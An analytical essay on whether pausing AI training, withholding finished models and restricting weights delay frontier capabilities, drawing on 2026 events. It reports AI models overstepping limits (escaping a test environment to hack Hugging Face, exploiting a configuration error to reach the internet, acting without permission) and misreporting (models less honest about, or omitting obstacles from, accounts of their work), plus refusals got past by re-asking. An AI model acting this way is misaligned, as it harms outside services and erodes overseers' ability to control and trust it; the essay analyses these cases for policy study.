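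If rivals' dates don't change, the delay to first creation is the smaller of the company's own delay, after catch-up, and its lead over them. Suppose the company that pauses for six months and then runs at 1.5 times normal speed began two months ahead. It would reach a near-term capability, originally due at month 6, four months late at month 10, but its rival would reach it at month 8, so first creation is only two months late. For more distant capabilities, catch-up reduces the company's own delay to less than its lead. The company would reach a capability due at month 15 at month 16, before its rival at month 17, so first creation is one month late.

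Two common objections to a unilateral pause therefore partly conflict: that the company will lose its lead, and that it will catch up afterwards, so the pause will have achieved nothing. In the old-rate model, a company with a two-month lead ends up four months behind and stays there, whereas in the catch-up model it regains its lead. A pause could have some of both effects, but the more a critic relies on overhang, the less permanent the damage they should expect to the company's competitive position.

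If all the leading developers pause together, the date a capability first exists depends on the best developer outside the agreement. Altman and Brockman want shared standards partly so that the more cautious companies don't fall behind. A national law would protect those companies only from competitors within its jurisdiction. AI Impacts warns that very strict American rules might encourage laboratories to leave, or soon make American laboratories irrelevant, unless the rules applied worldwide.

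### From the 2023 letter to the pauses of 2026

In March 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter about AI training. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Its signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. None of the leading developers paused.

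Even full compliance with the letter might not have delayed the next generation of models by six months. In April 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so something other than a pause was probably already delaying it. Google was training its first Gemini model that spring and might have lost more time if the model had counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Developers below GPT-4's level could have kept training and narrowed the gap. The letter therefore provides no evidence about how quickly companies catch up.

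In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

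OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. OpenAI first described the run as "planned" and later as "restarted", so it is unclear whether the hold interrupted the run or postponed its start. OpenAI says the larger runs it held back were for future versions of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. It released Astra itself on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), six days after restarting the run. The longer hold therefore mostly affected the creation of Astra's successors. OpenAI says it also delayed parts of Astra's own development and release, but does not say by how much.

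The most informative evidence is how OpenAI reallocated its computing power. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, meaning roughly that it could break into well-protected systems without human guidance, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, Astra-class models received 59.2% less computing power for reinforcement learning than before, while other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had only about a quarter of this computing power at the start of the week, and that the total fell by about 2%.

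This is good evidence that restricting one model moves research elsewhere instead of stopping it, at least in the short term. Some of what researchers learned on other models would presumably help with Astra later. The example is much weaker evidence about a complete halt, because researchers would have no unrestricted model to switch to. It also covers only one week at one company, and computing power is an imperfect measure of progress, since the week's work might have been nearly as useful as the work it replaced or largely a way to keep the chips busy.

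Other effects of the pause may have slowed OpenAI for longer. The company says its stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and teams had to rebuild their experiments to work within the new restrictions. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute (computation spent running models) it covers. If chips are the bottleneck, training could run slightly slower after the pause than before. In the formula above, s would then be below 1, and the delay would grow over time instead of shrinking.

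OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, and reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The September pause was shorter than the two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack, but it seems to have been broader in that it also stopped internal inference, which limits how much the most capable models can help researchers build the next ones. OpenAI still used teams of AI agents during the pause to look for weaknesses in its own defences.

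Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". Google, a close competitor, announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed, with restricted access at first. The announcement shows that OpenAI's pause did not delay the rest of the frontier. It doesn't show that Google gained from the pause, because Google must have trained the model before the announcement.

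By mid-November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted was scoring slightly lower than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. Astra 6.2 might have come out earlier or scored higher without the pauses, but OpenAI has published no schedule to compare it with. Because a rival was that close, the 11 days OpenAI paused in September probably delayed the first creation of any capability by less than 11 days, and perhaps not at all for capabilities where Anthropic or Google was already ahead.

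## What holding back a finished model changes

Holding back a finished model changes when the public gets access to its capabilities, and perhaps when the next model arrives. The developer can publish weaker versions first, start with selected users, release the model with its dangerous functions switched off, or cancel the release. In each case the developer still has the full capabilities, and its staff can keep using the model and train other models unless a separate rule stops them.

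| Model | Existed by | General release | Who had it in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019 | November 2019 | OpenAI and a few research partners |
| Claude 1, early version | 2022 | March 2023 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos | February 2026 | June 2026 | Anthropic, then a few dozen organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | September 2026, without its strongest cyber functions | OpenAI and a small group of testers |
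| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Cancelled | OpenAI |

### Weaker versions first: GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but decided it was too dangerous to release in full and published only a small version with about 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August. The full model came out in November with 1.5 billion weights, 1/270 as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the research team that built GPT-2, as Tech Trenches notes.

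OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so it could watch what people did with one version before publishing the next. Because OpenAI was publishing the weights, each version spread on the day of its release. Its researchers were free to go on to GPT-3, a far larger model announced in 2020.

OpenAI released the full model almost nine months after announcing it. But in August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published a model of the same size, which they had trained themselves. If their model was as good as OpenAI's, the public waited only about six months for the capability.

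### Selected users first: Claude Mythos

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. In a post on X on 21 October 2026, Amodei wrote that the company first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them, according to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*, a late-May opinion column in Mint, says that a few dozen outside organisations and Anthropic's own staff had access.

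The decision to hold Mythos back probably delayed its release by less than the full four-month lag from February to June, because Anthropic would have tested the model for some time even if it had been harmless. If ordinary testing would have taken six weeks, the delay was about two and a half months.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This seems to be a claim about products. Rivals kept training and releasing models between February and June, so Mythos had a smaller lead over what customers could buy elsewhere when it went on sale. He can't have meant that the company lost months of research, because its staff had the model throughout.

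The claim is plausible, but there is little evidence of how large the cost was. Amodei was answering a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially, so he had a reason to make the cost sound large. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, the technology writer Ramez Naam put Mythos on Epoch AI's capabilities index in April and found it only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, which suggests a smaller lead. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the comparison is meaningful. Mowshowitz thinks it is, but he also thinks the index underrates Claude models. The lead may also have been narrow in general but much wider in hacking, the ability Anthropic was worried about.

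### Dangerous functions switched off: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to selected users first, but that stage was short. A limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September, and OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers would get it "over the coming days". OpenAI held back some functions for longer. The public version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate an attack on a security flaw, and OpenAI's safety systems can interrupt work that looks like offensive hacking (The Next Web, 2026). Axios reported that only a small group of trusted testers got the strongest cyber capabilities.

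Astra's ordinary programming skills therefore reached general release in early September, while its ability to write exploits did not. OpenAI planned to widen the limited release by giving vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer legitimate defensive requests. Restrictions can also differ between paying customers, because OpenAI trained the model so that the company can make it more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

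This is the least burdensome way for a developer to hold something back, because it can still sell the model and learn from its users, and its researchers lose nothing. But the hold lasts only as long as the safeguards work. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that when OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.2, Astra's successor, it found that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and had to adjust which high-risk requests they would refuse.

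### Cancellation: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The launch had been days or weeks away, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without human help, but it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

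OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of delaying a model's release without delaying its creation. OpenAI had already built and tested the model, and it planned to use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but had "an extremely high bar" for what it shipped to users, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). A model that doesn't meet that bar may still be useful in research.

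This case does not fully isolate the effect of holding back a finished model. None of these accounts mentions whether OpenAI's staff went on using GPT-6.1. The cancellation also fell within OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. OpenAI said the pause had not affected GPT-6.1, so the company seems to have made the two decisions separately. If work on the next model slowed that week, the pause was the likely cause.

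Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, while most outlets called it a cancellation. Both words fit, because OpenAI cancelled a product but only delayed the capability, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the gap at "nearly two months", counting from the announcement in September, but the count should start on the day in October when GPT-6.1 would have come out. If GPT-6.2 can do everything GPT-6.1 could, the public got those abilities between 17 and 47 days late.

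It is hard to tell how much OpenAI fixed in that time. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, a fault similar to one that had held back GPT-6.1. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests to know whether GPT-6.2 was an improvement.

### Whether a hold slows or speeds the next model

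A developer that holds a model back loses sales and information about how people use the model, which should slow its later training. The delay may also free staff and chips that would have served customers, which should speed up that training. People who discuss release delays often assume only one of these effects.

The case that holding back a finished model slows AI development rests mostly on lost revenue. Amodei has said that holding back Claude 1 in 2022 was "very commercially expensive" and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*. Even so, Anthropic was building some of the world's most capable models four years later. The lost sales may have slowed it, but investors evidently replaced much of the money. Similarly, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, seven weeks after it cancelled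 GPT-6.1.

The loss of user data is harder to assess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of how often the model makes things up in cases that users had flagged, so customers help OpenAI find faults. The card also describes a test that uses the company's internal traffic on Codex, its coding tool, so a developer with thousands of employees can apparently replace some of what it would have learned from customers. Both examples are of testing, though, and show little about how much user data improves training.

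A hold also frees fewer staff than one might expect. Mint described Anthropic in May as racing to get Mythos ready for the market, so the people preparing the launch were still busy, and others had to build the safeguards needed before release. A cancellation should free more people, because nobody has to prepare the launch. Reporter.gr says OpenAI intended to focus on making future models safer and expected them to be more capable too. But some of the people who would have launched GPT-6.1 presumably had to correct its faults before OpenAI could release GPT-6.2.

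Whether holding back a model reduces chip use depends on what customers do instead. Most of them keep using an older model, which also needs chips. If the new model is larger, as Mythos was compared with Anthropic's Opus models, each answer probably takes more computing, so withholding it saves some. If the new model is more efficient, withholding it may use more chips than releasing it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that both new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If OpenAI had held them back, its customers might have kept using more computing to get worse results.

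As an invented example, suppose a developer that releases its new model would use 40% of its chips to serve customers and 60% for research. If it holds the model back for four months, customers use older models, which need only 35%. Research then gets 65% of the chips instead of 60%, which is about 8% more computing power. If research speed were proportional to computing power, the developer would gain about ten days' worth of extra research over the four months. It would probably gain less, since researchers also need time to think and write code.

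Now suppose the hold also costs the developer sales that would have paid for 3% of next year's computing. If the developer cannot raise the money elsewhere, it loses up to 11 days over that year. This loss nearly cancels the gain from the freed chips, and small changes to the assumptions would change which is larger. The developer can use the freed chips at once, but the lost revenue matters only when it would have been spent, so the same hold could bring the next model forward slightly and delay the one after it.

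The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research concerns companies' internal use of AI. According to Tech Trenches, METR attributed around 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's own use of AI. But METR also found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% later in the year. For much of that time, Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public.

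The hold probably did not cause this acceleration, since Anthropic's researchers would presumably have used Mythos just as much if customers had had it too. AI also did not help much with creating Mythos. In April, Anthropic said that the advances it could identify behind the model came from human researchers, and Mowshowitz notes that any effect of using Mythos itself would show up only some months later. The figures do suggest that a release delay does not stop the fastest known feedback. A developer that wants to slow its next model must also restrict internal use, as Anthropic did with its 14-day waiting period.

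OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model it had released that met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework, meaning it could contribute substantially to AI research. OpenAI was already using the model internally, under controls similar to those for outside users, according to Mowshowitz. Holding it back from the public would still have left it with OpenAI's own researchers, who were best placed to build a better one. Whether models kept inside a company are themselves dangerous is a question about misalignment.

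### When a rival releases an equal model

As with first creation, a company that holds back a finished model delays public access only until a rival releases an equally capable one. If it keeps waiting after that, it loses customers without keeping the capability from anyone.

Anthropic had an early version of Claude 1 in 2022 but did not release it, because Amodei and his colleagues feared starting an arms race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Amodei said that once someone else had started the race, Anthropic could release its model too. He thinks "the world gained a few months".

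That estimate covers two different gains. First, the public got a capable chatbot later, with the delay running from when Claude could have launched to when ChatGPT did. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Anthropic's continued hold added little or nothing to that delay. Second, rivals may have begun racing later, in which case withholding Claude also delayed when other companies built their later models. This second effect could have been the more important one, but that depends on whether a chatbot from a little-known company would have caused the same rush as ChatGPT, which nobody can know.

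A rival's model ends the effect of holding a model back only if it matches that model in the ability that matters. A competitor's better programming assistant does not do this for exploit-writing if it also refuses to write exploits. In October 2026 Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits, according to Constantin. If Anthropic had never released Mythos, holding it back might have stopped making much difference to exploit-writing after about eight months, provided people could get GLM-5.3 to write exploits. The effect might have lasted longer if GLM-5.3's developers learned from Mythos after its release in June.

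Rivals may also change their plans. A company that sees the leader waiting may hurry to win the leader's customers, which shortens the public delay, or may feel able to test its own model for longer, which lengthens it. OpenAI's forecasters expected the second kind of effect from a later GPT-4 launch, which they predicted would reduce racing. No comparable forecast exists for Mythos or GPT-6.1.

Holding back a finished model is in tension with Amodei's own strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic is meant to raise the standard for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible, and he says this works only if the company is at the frontier. But by his account, the Mythos hold used up much of Anthropic's lead. A company that follows this strategy alone can hold back a model only for about as long as its lead lasts, and it is unlikely to know how long that is until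 a rival launches.

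## How fast capabilities spread to other developers and users

When a rival launches a model with the same capability, one more rich company has it. Spread takes longer because it requires many independent actors to have the capability in a form that no single company can switch off. How much longer it takes depends on how fast the cost of reproducing a model falls and how many actors can avoid that cost.

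### The access and performance effects

Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. Chips do more calculation per dollar, and better algorithms need less calculation for the same result. The paper combines the two in one expression for a model's performance p:

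p = f_a(f_h(i))

A developer spends an amount of money i on training. The function f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time. This lowers the price of any fixed level of performance, so more actors can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same money also buys a better model, so the biggest spenders reach higher performance than before, which they call the performance effect.

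They illustrate both with three actors, each with a constant budget. A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor (such as a company building AI into its own products) spends moderately, and an individual spends very little. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. At time 0, nobody can afford to train a model that passes it. Efficiency then improves enough for the large investor to train one at time 1, the secondary actor at time 2, and the individual at time 3. By then, the large investor's models perform far above the threshold.

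In this picture, poorer actors keep reaching levels the leader has already passed, but they catch up only if performance hits a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later improvements gave the leaders almost no advantage. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar ceiling. For example, a criminal breaking into a poorly defended company gains little from a model much better than the job requires.

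A pause stops the developers who obey it from using better chips and methods to train more capable models (the performance effect). But as long as chips and methods improve, existing capabilities keep spreading to more developers (the access effect). Pilz and colleagues warn that during an extended pause, more and more actors would become able to build dangerous models.

### How long a follower takes

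The access effect gives a simple formula for the wait. Suppose the pioneer spends K on the first model with some capability, and the cost of training an equal one falls by a factor g each year. After t years it costs K/gᵗ. An actor with a budget of K/R can afford it once gᵗ = R, so

t = ln R / ln g

The table applies this to a pioneer that spent $500 million.

| Follower's budget | Wait if g = 3 | Wait if g = 6 | Wait if g = 60 |
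|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million (R = 10) | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| $5 million (R = 100) | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| $50,000 (R = 10,000) | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |

A follower whose budget grows reaches the same capability sooner. If it doubles its spending every year, a g of 3 has the same effect as a g of 6. R can also be small from the start, because some dangerous abilities don't need an expensive model. AlphaFold, an early system for predicting protein shapes, took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

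The highest and lowest values of g in the table come from *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the paper argues that governments should preserve their ability to halt AI development. These estimates leave out cheaper chips. If calculation per dollar also doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips, a g of 3 becomes about 4.2, and the wait at R = 100 falls from 4.2 years to 3.2 years.

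The estimates differ more than those for any other input in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which models how AI speeds up AI research.

There is little data on how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a direct method of estimating this, which is to find later models that match an earlier model's capability with less training compute and fit a line through them. The line can be fitted to as few as three models, so one unusual model can move it a lot.

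The estimate of g also depends on the dates chosen. DeepSeek-V2 beat GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond with about a twentieth of the compute. This implies a g of about 13 if measured over the 14 months between their releases, or about 5.5 if measured over the 21 months from the end of GPT-4's training. Using a different exam would probably change the estimate too.

The rate of algorithmic progress also seems to depend on the size of the training run. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an earlier study estimated that better algorithms brought a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain may have been 20-fold, or 1.35 times a year. Reproducing a frontier model takes far more operations than that, so this is an extreme case, but it suggests that rates measured on large runs may be too high for developers with very small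 budgets. The paper also attributes 72% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to a single change, from an older network design to the transformer, which today's language models use. Followers may therefore wait years for a breakthrough and then catch up suddenly.

### Shortcuts past the training cost

Followers often catch up sooner than the formula predicts. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training compute. The formula predicts that a follower with an eleventh of the compute would need 2.2 years if g is 3, and seven months even if g is 60. Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the real ratio may be smaller.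 Moonshot may also have benefited from other companies' work.

Copying methods helps other developers catch up. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of its own, R1, four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up.

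Leading companies now publish much less about their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. According to Pilz and colleagues, knowledge of these methods now spreads mainly through employees who change companies. Even a rival that learned everything about a new model on launch day would have to train its own, which might take three months.

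Epoch's newsletter tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, while MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Smaller copies perform worse. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

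Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying to train it. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that a single cluster with only a few chips can run it. Thieves who steal a model's weights also avoid the training cost. Weights are easy to carry, since those of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Models also get cheaper to use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on hacking tasks that they solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Low prices matter most to people who could never have paid to train a model, though buying access from a company does not count as spread.

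A release delay closes some of these routes and leaves others open:

| Route | What the follower must still pay for | While the leader withholds its model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | A full training run at current prices | Open |
| Copied methods | A training run, with less experimenting | Partly open, because staff still change jobs |
| Distillation | A smaller training run | Closed, unless a chosen outside user passes on outputs |
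| Open weights | Computers to run the model | Closed for this model, but a rival may publish an equal one |
| Stolen weights | The theft, and computers to run the model | Open |
| Paid access | Each use | Closed to the public |

The open routes mostly suit rich or highly skilled actors, such as large companies and intelligence agencies. A release delay therefore holds back small groups more than it does states.

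### Measured lags

Most measurements of spread compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If Epoch required the open model to have a higher score, the average lag would be six months.

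AISI's July 2026 study covered only hacking. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu AI released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. AISI also tested models on complete attacks against simulated company networks, and estimates that one of these attacks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on these attacks, almost seven months after Opus 4.5 was released. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from a small set of networks. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled partway lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

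AISI found a longer lag, of 6 to 10 months, for open models released between January and September 2025, which suggests that open models were catching up. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that the successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of hacking ability. This is a good reason to doubt that the lag is shrinking steadily, though it doesn't show that the lag grew again, because the methods differ. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on 291 offensive hacking tasks. The length of task that frontier models could complete was also doubling about every 5.7 months, so open models could presumably handle tasks about half as long.

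These lags are measured from one release to another, so they leave out the time a closed model exists before its release. An open model that equalled Mythos in October 2026 would come four months after Mythos's general release but eight months after its creation. If Anthropic had held Mythos back until August, the lag between releases would have been only two months, even if no rival had worked any faster. Epoch warns that its estimate may understate the gap because closed developers do not always release their best models.

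Scores on public tests may also make open models look better than they are, because their developers seem to tune them more heavily for those tests. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI's results overstate the gap, though by less, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models.

A lag can also be measured only for a level that open models have already reached, and the next level may take longer. In yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), GLM-5.2 scores 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not predict when an open model would reach that score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that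 GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI says its own result does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps it saw from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

### From rich laboratories to small groups

Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot have far less compute than OpenAI, but they can afford large training runs and skilled researchers. A group with $50,000 can't, and by the formula it would take two to eight years to reach the level of a $500 million model. If a company like these publishes the weights of a model that capable, the group gets the capability that day. How long small groups wait depends heavily on whether a handful of companies keep publishing their weights.

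Companies change their minds about whether to publish their models. Baidu gave up its closed approach after DeepSeek published R1, while Alibaba, according to Epoch AI, had recently shown signs of becoming more closed. If every developer close behind the leaders stopped publishing its models, small groups could again have to wait years, rather than months, for similar capabilities.

Ordinary users who are willing to pay can use a closed model from its general release, with whatever safeguards it has, long before an equally capable open model exists. Those who want to run a model privately at home need one small enough for a consumer graphics card. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that such models matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Firms and schools take even longer to change how they work.

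### Measures aimed at spread

A measure that blocks one way for a capability to spread delays it only until the next-quickest way becomes available. Suppose thieves would get a model's weights one month after its creation, and someone would publish an equally capable open-weight model after seven months. Perfect security would then delay spread by six months. The delay is still valuable if defenders use the time, which AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer.

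Weight security has to work from the day a model exists, because developers cannot undo a theft. Barnett points out that even if every copy of a dangerous model were deleted, its owner might be unable to prove this to other governments. This supports Anthropic's decision to build its restricted clusters before starting its next pretraining run. Security against theft does not burden customers if it leaves ordinary paid access unchanged, but it does not stop rivals from training their own models.

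To limit distillation, a developer can withhold its best model, sell it only to selected customers, or block accounts that collect answers in bulk. If distilling cuts costs by a further factor of five, a follower with a tenth of the pioneer's budget arrives after about 8 months instead of 25 when g is 3, and after 2 months instead of 7 when g is 60. A developer that sells its model probably can't stop distillation entirely, because a rival could spread 4 billion tokens over many accounts. Withholding the model works better, but it also keeps the model from honest customers.

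Restrictions on open weights would do the most to hold back small groups, because open weights are the only way such groups can get a near-frontier model without stealing it or waiting years. The safeguards in a published model are also weak. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. But the strongest open-weight models in AISI's study were Chinese, so an American rule alone would leave small groups their quickest way to get a near-frontier model. The United States had no such rule as of August 2026, and the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

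Restricting open weights also has drawbacks. Open weights let organisations run models without sending private data to anyone, and some safety research needs direct access to weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that hospitals cannot change tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can. A fixed wait before publication would keep most of the benefits and give defenders some time, provided foreign developers also waited.

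Chip controls increase R for the developers they cover. Each doubling of the compute gap adds ln 2 / ln g years to the wait, which is nearly eight months at a g of 3 but only two months at a g of 60. The controls therefore delay spread much more if efficiency improves slowly, and nobody knows whether it does. Smuggling chips and renting them through foreign cloud services weaken the controls. Epoch expects them to help keep Chinese companies from narrowing the gap much for two or three years, but is less sure about later years.

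Governments can track new chips more easily than chips already sold, because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips. But chip controls do little against an actor who already has a model's weights and needs only a few chips to run it. They can still limit how many copies that actor runs at once, which hinders a state planning thousands of simultaneous attacks more than a criminal planning one.

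## Misalignment: why the risk can begin before release

Criminals can't misuse a model until they get access to it, so a developer can keep it from many of them by not releasing it. This gives much less protection against misalignment, because the developer itself is running the model, often for months before anyone else can. If a misaligned system can do harm once it can act, and it can act during training, testing and internal use, then a release delay alone leaves much of the risk in place.

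### What a model can do before release

A model acts when its output changes something in the world, such as when it runs code, edits a file or persuades someone to do something. To do serious harm, it also needs enough skill and an aim its developer didn't intend. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, similarly distinguishes means, motive and opportunity. A misaligned model with little skill is mostly a nuisance, and nobody knows exactly how capable a model must be before its actions become dangerous.

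In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei estimated that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents more capable than that summer's but just as misaligned could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). This is one executive's guess, and critics have accused his company of hype.

A model gets more opportunities to act during development. In pretraining it only predicts text and has no tools, so it can do very little. Reinforcement learning often gives it tools, because a model learns to write working software by running code. To find out whether a model can hack, testers have to let it try. Staff then give it real work on the company's own systems. The risk therefore starts around the time of reinforcement learning. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which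 is strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release. Amodei has admitted to similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic, caused partly by faulty training environments that the company had failed to filter out.

A misaligned model could also do damage that nobody outside the company notices at first. If staff use it to write training code or check safety results, it might pass its faults on to its successor. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic warned that if AI systems came to build their successors by themselves, occasional faults could build up over the generations, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lost control of the systems.

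### Keeping the best models in-house

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. It reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their internal models, which were far more powerful than the public ones. One proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use and offer outsiders narrower products for business, science or mathematics. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

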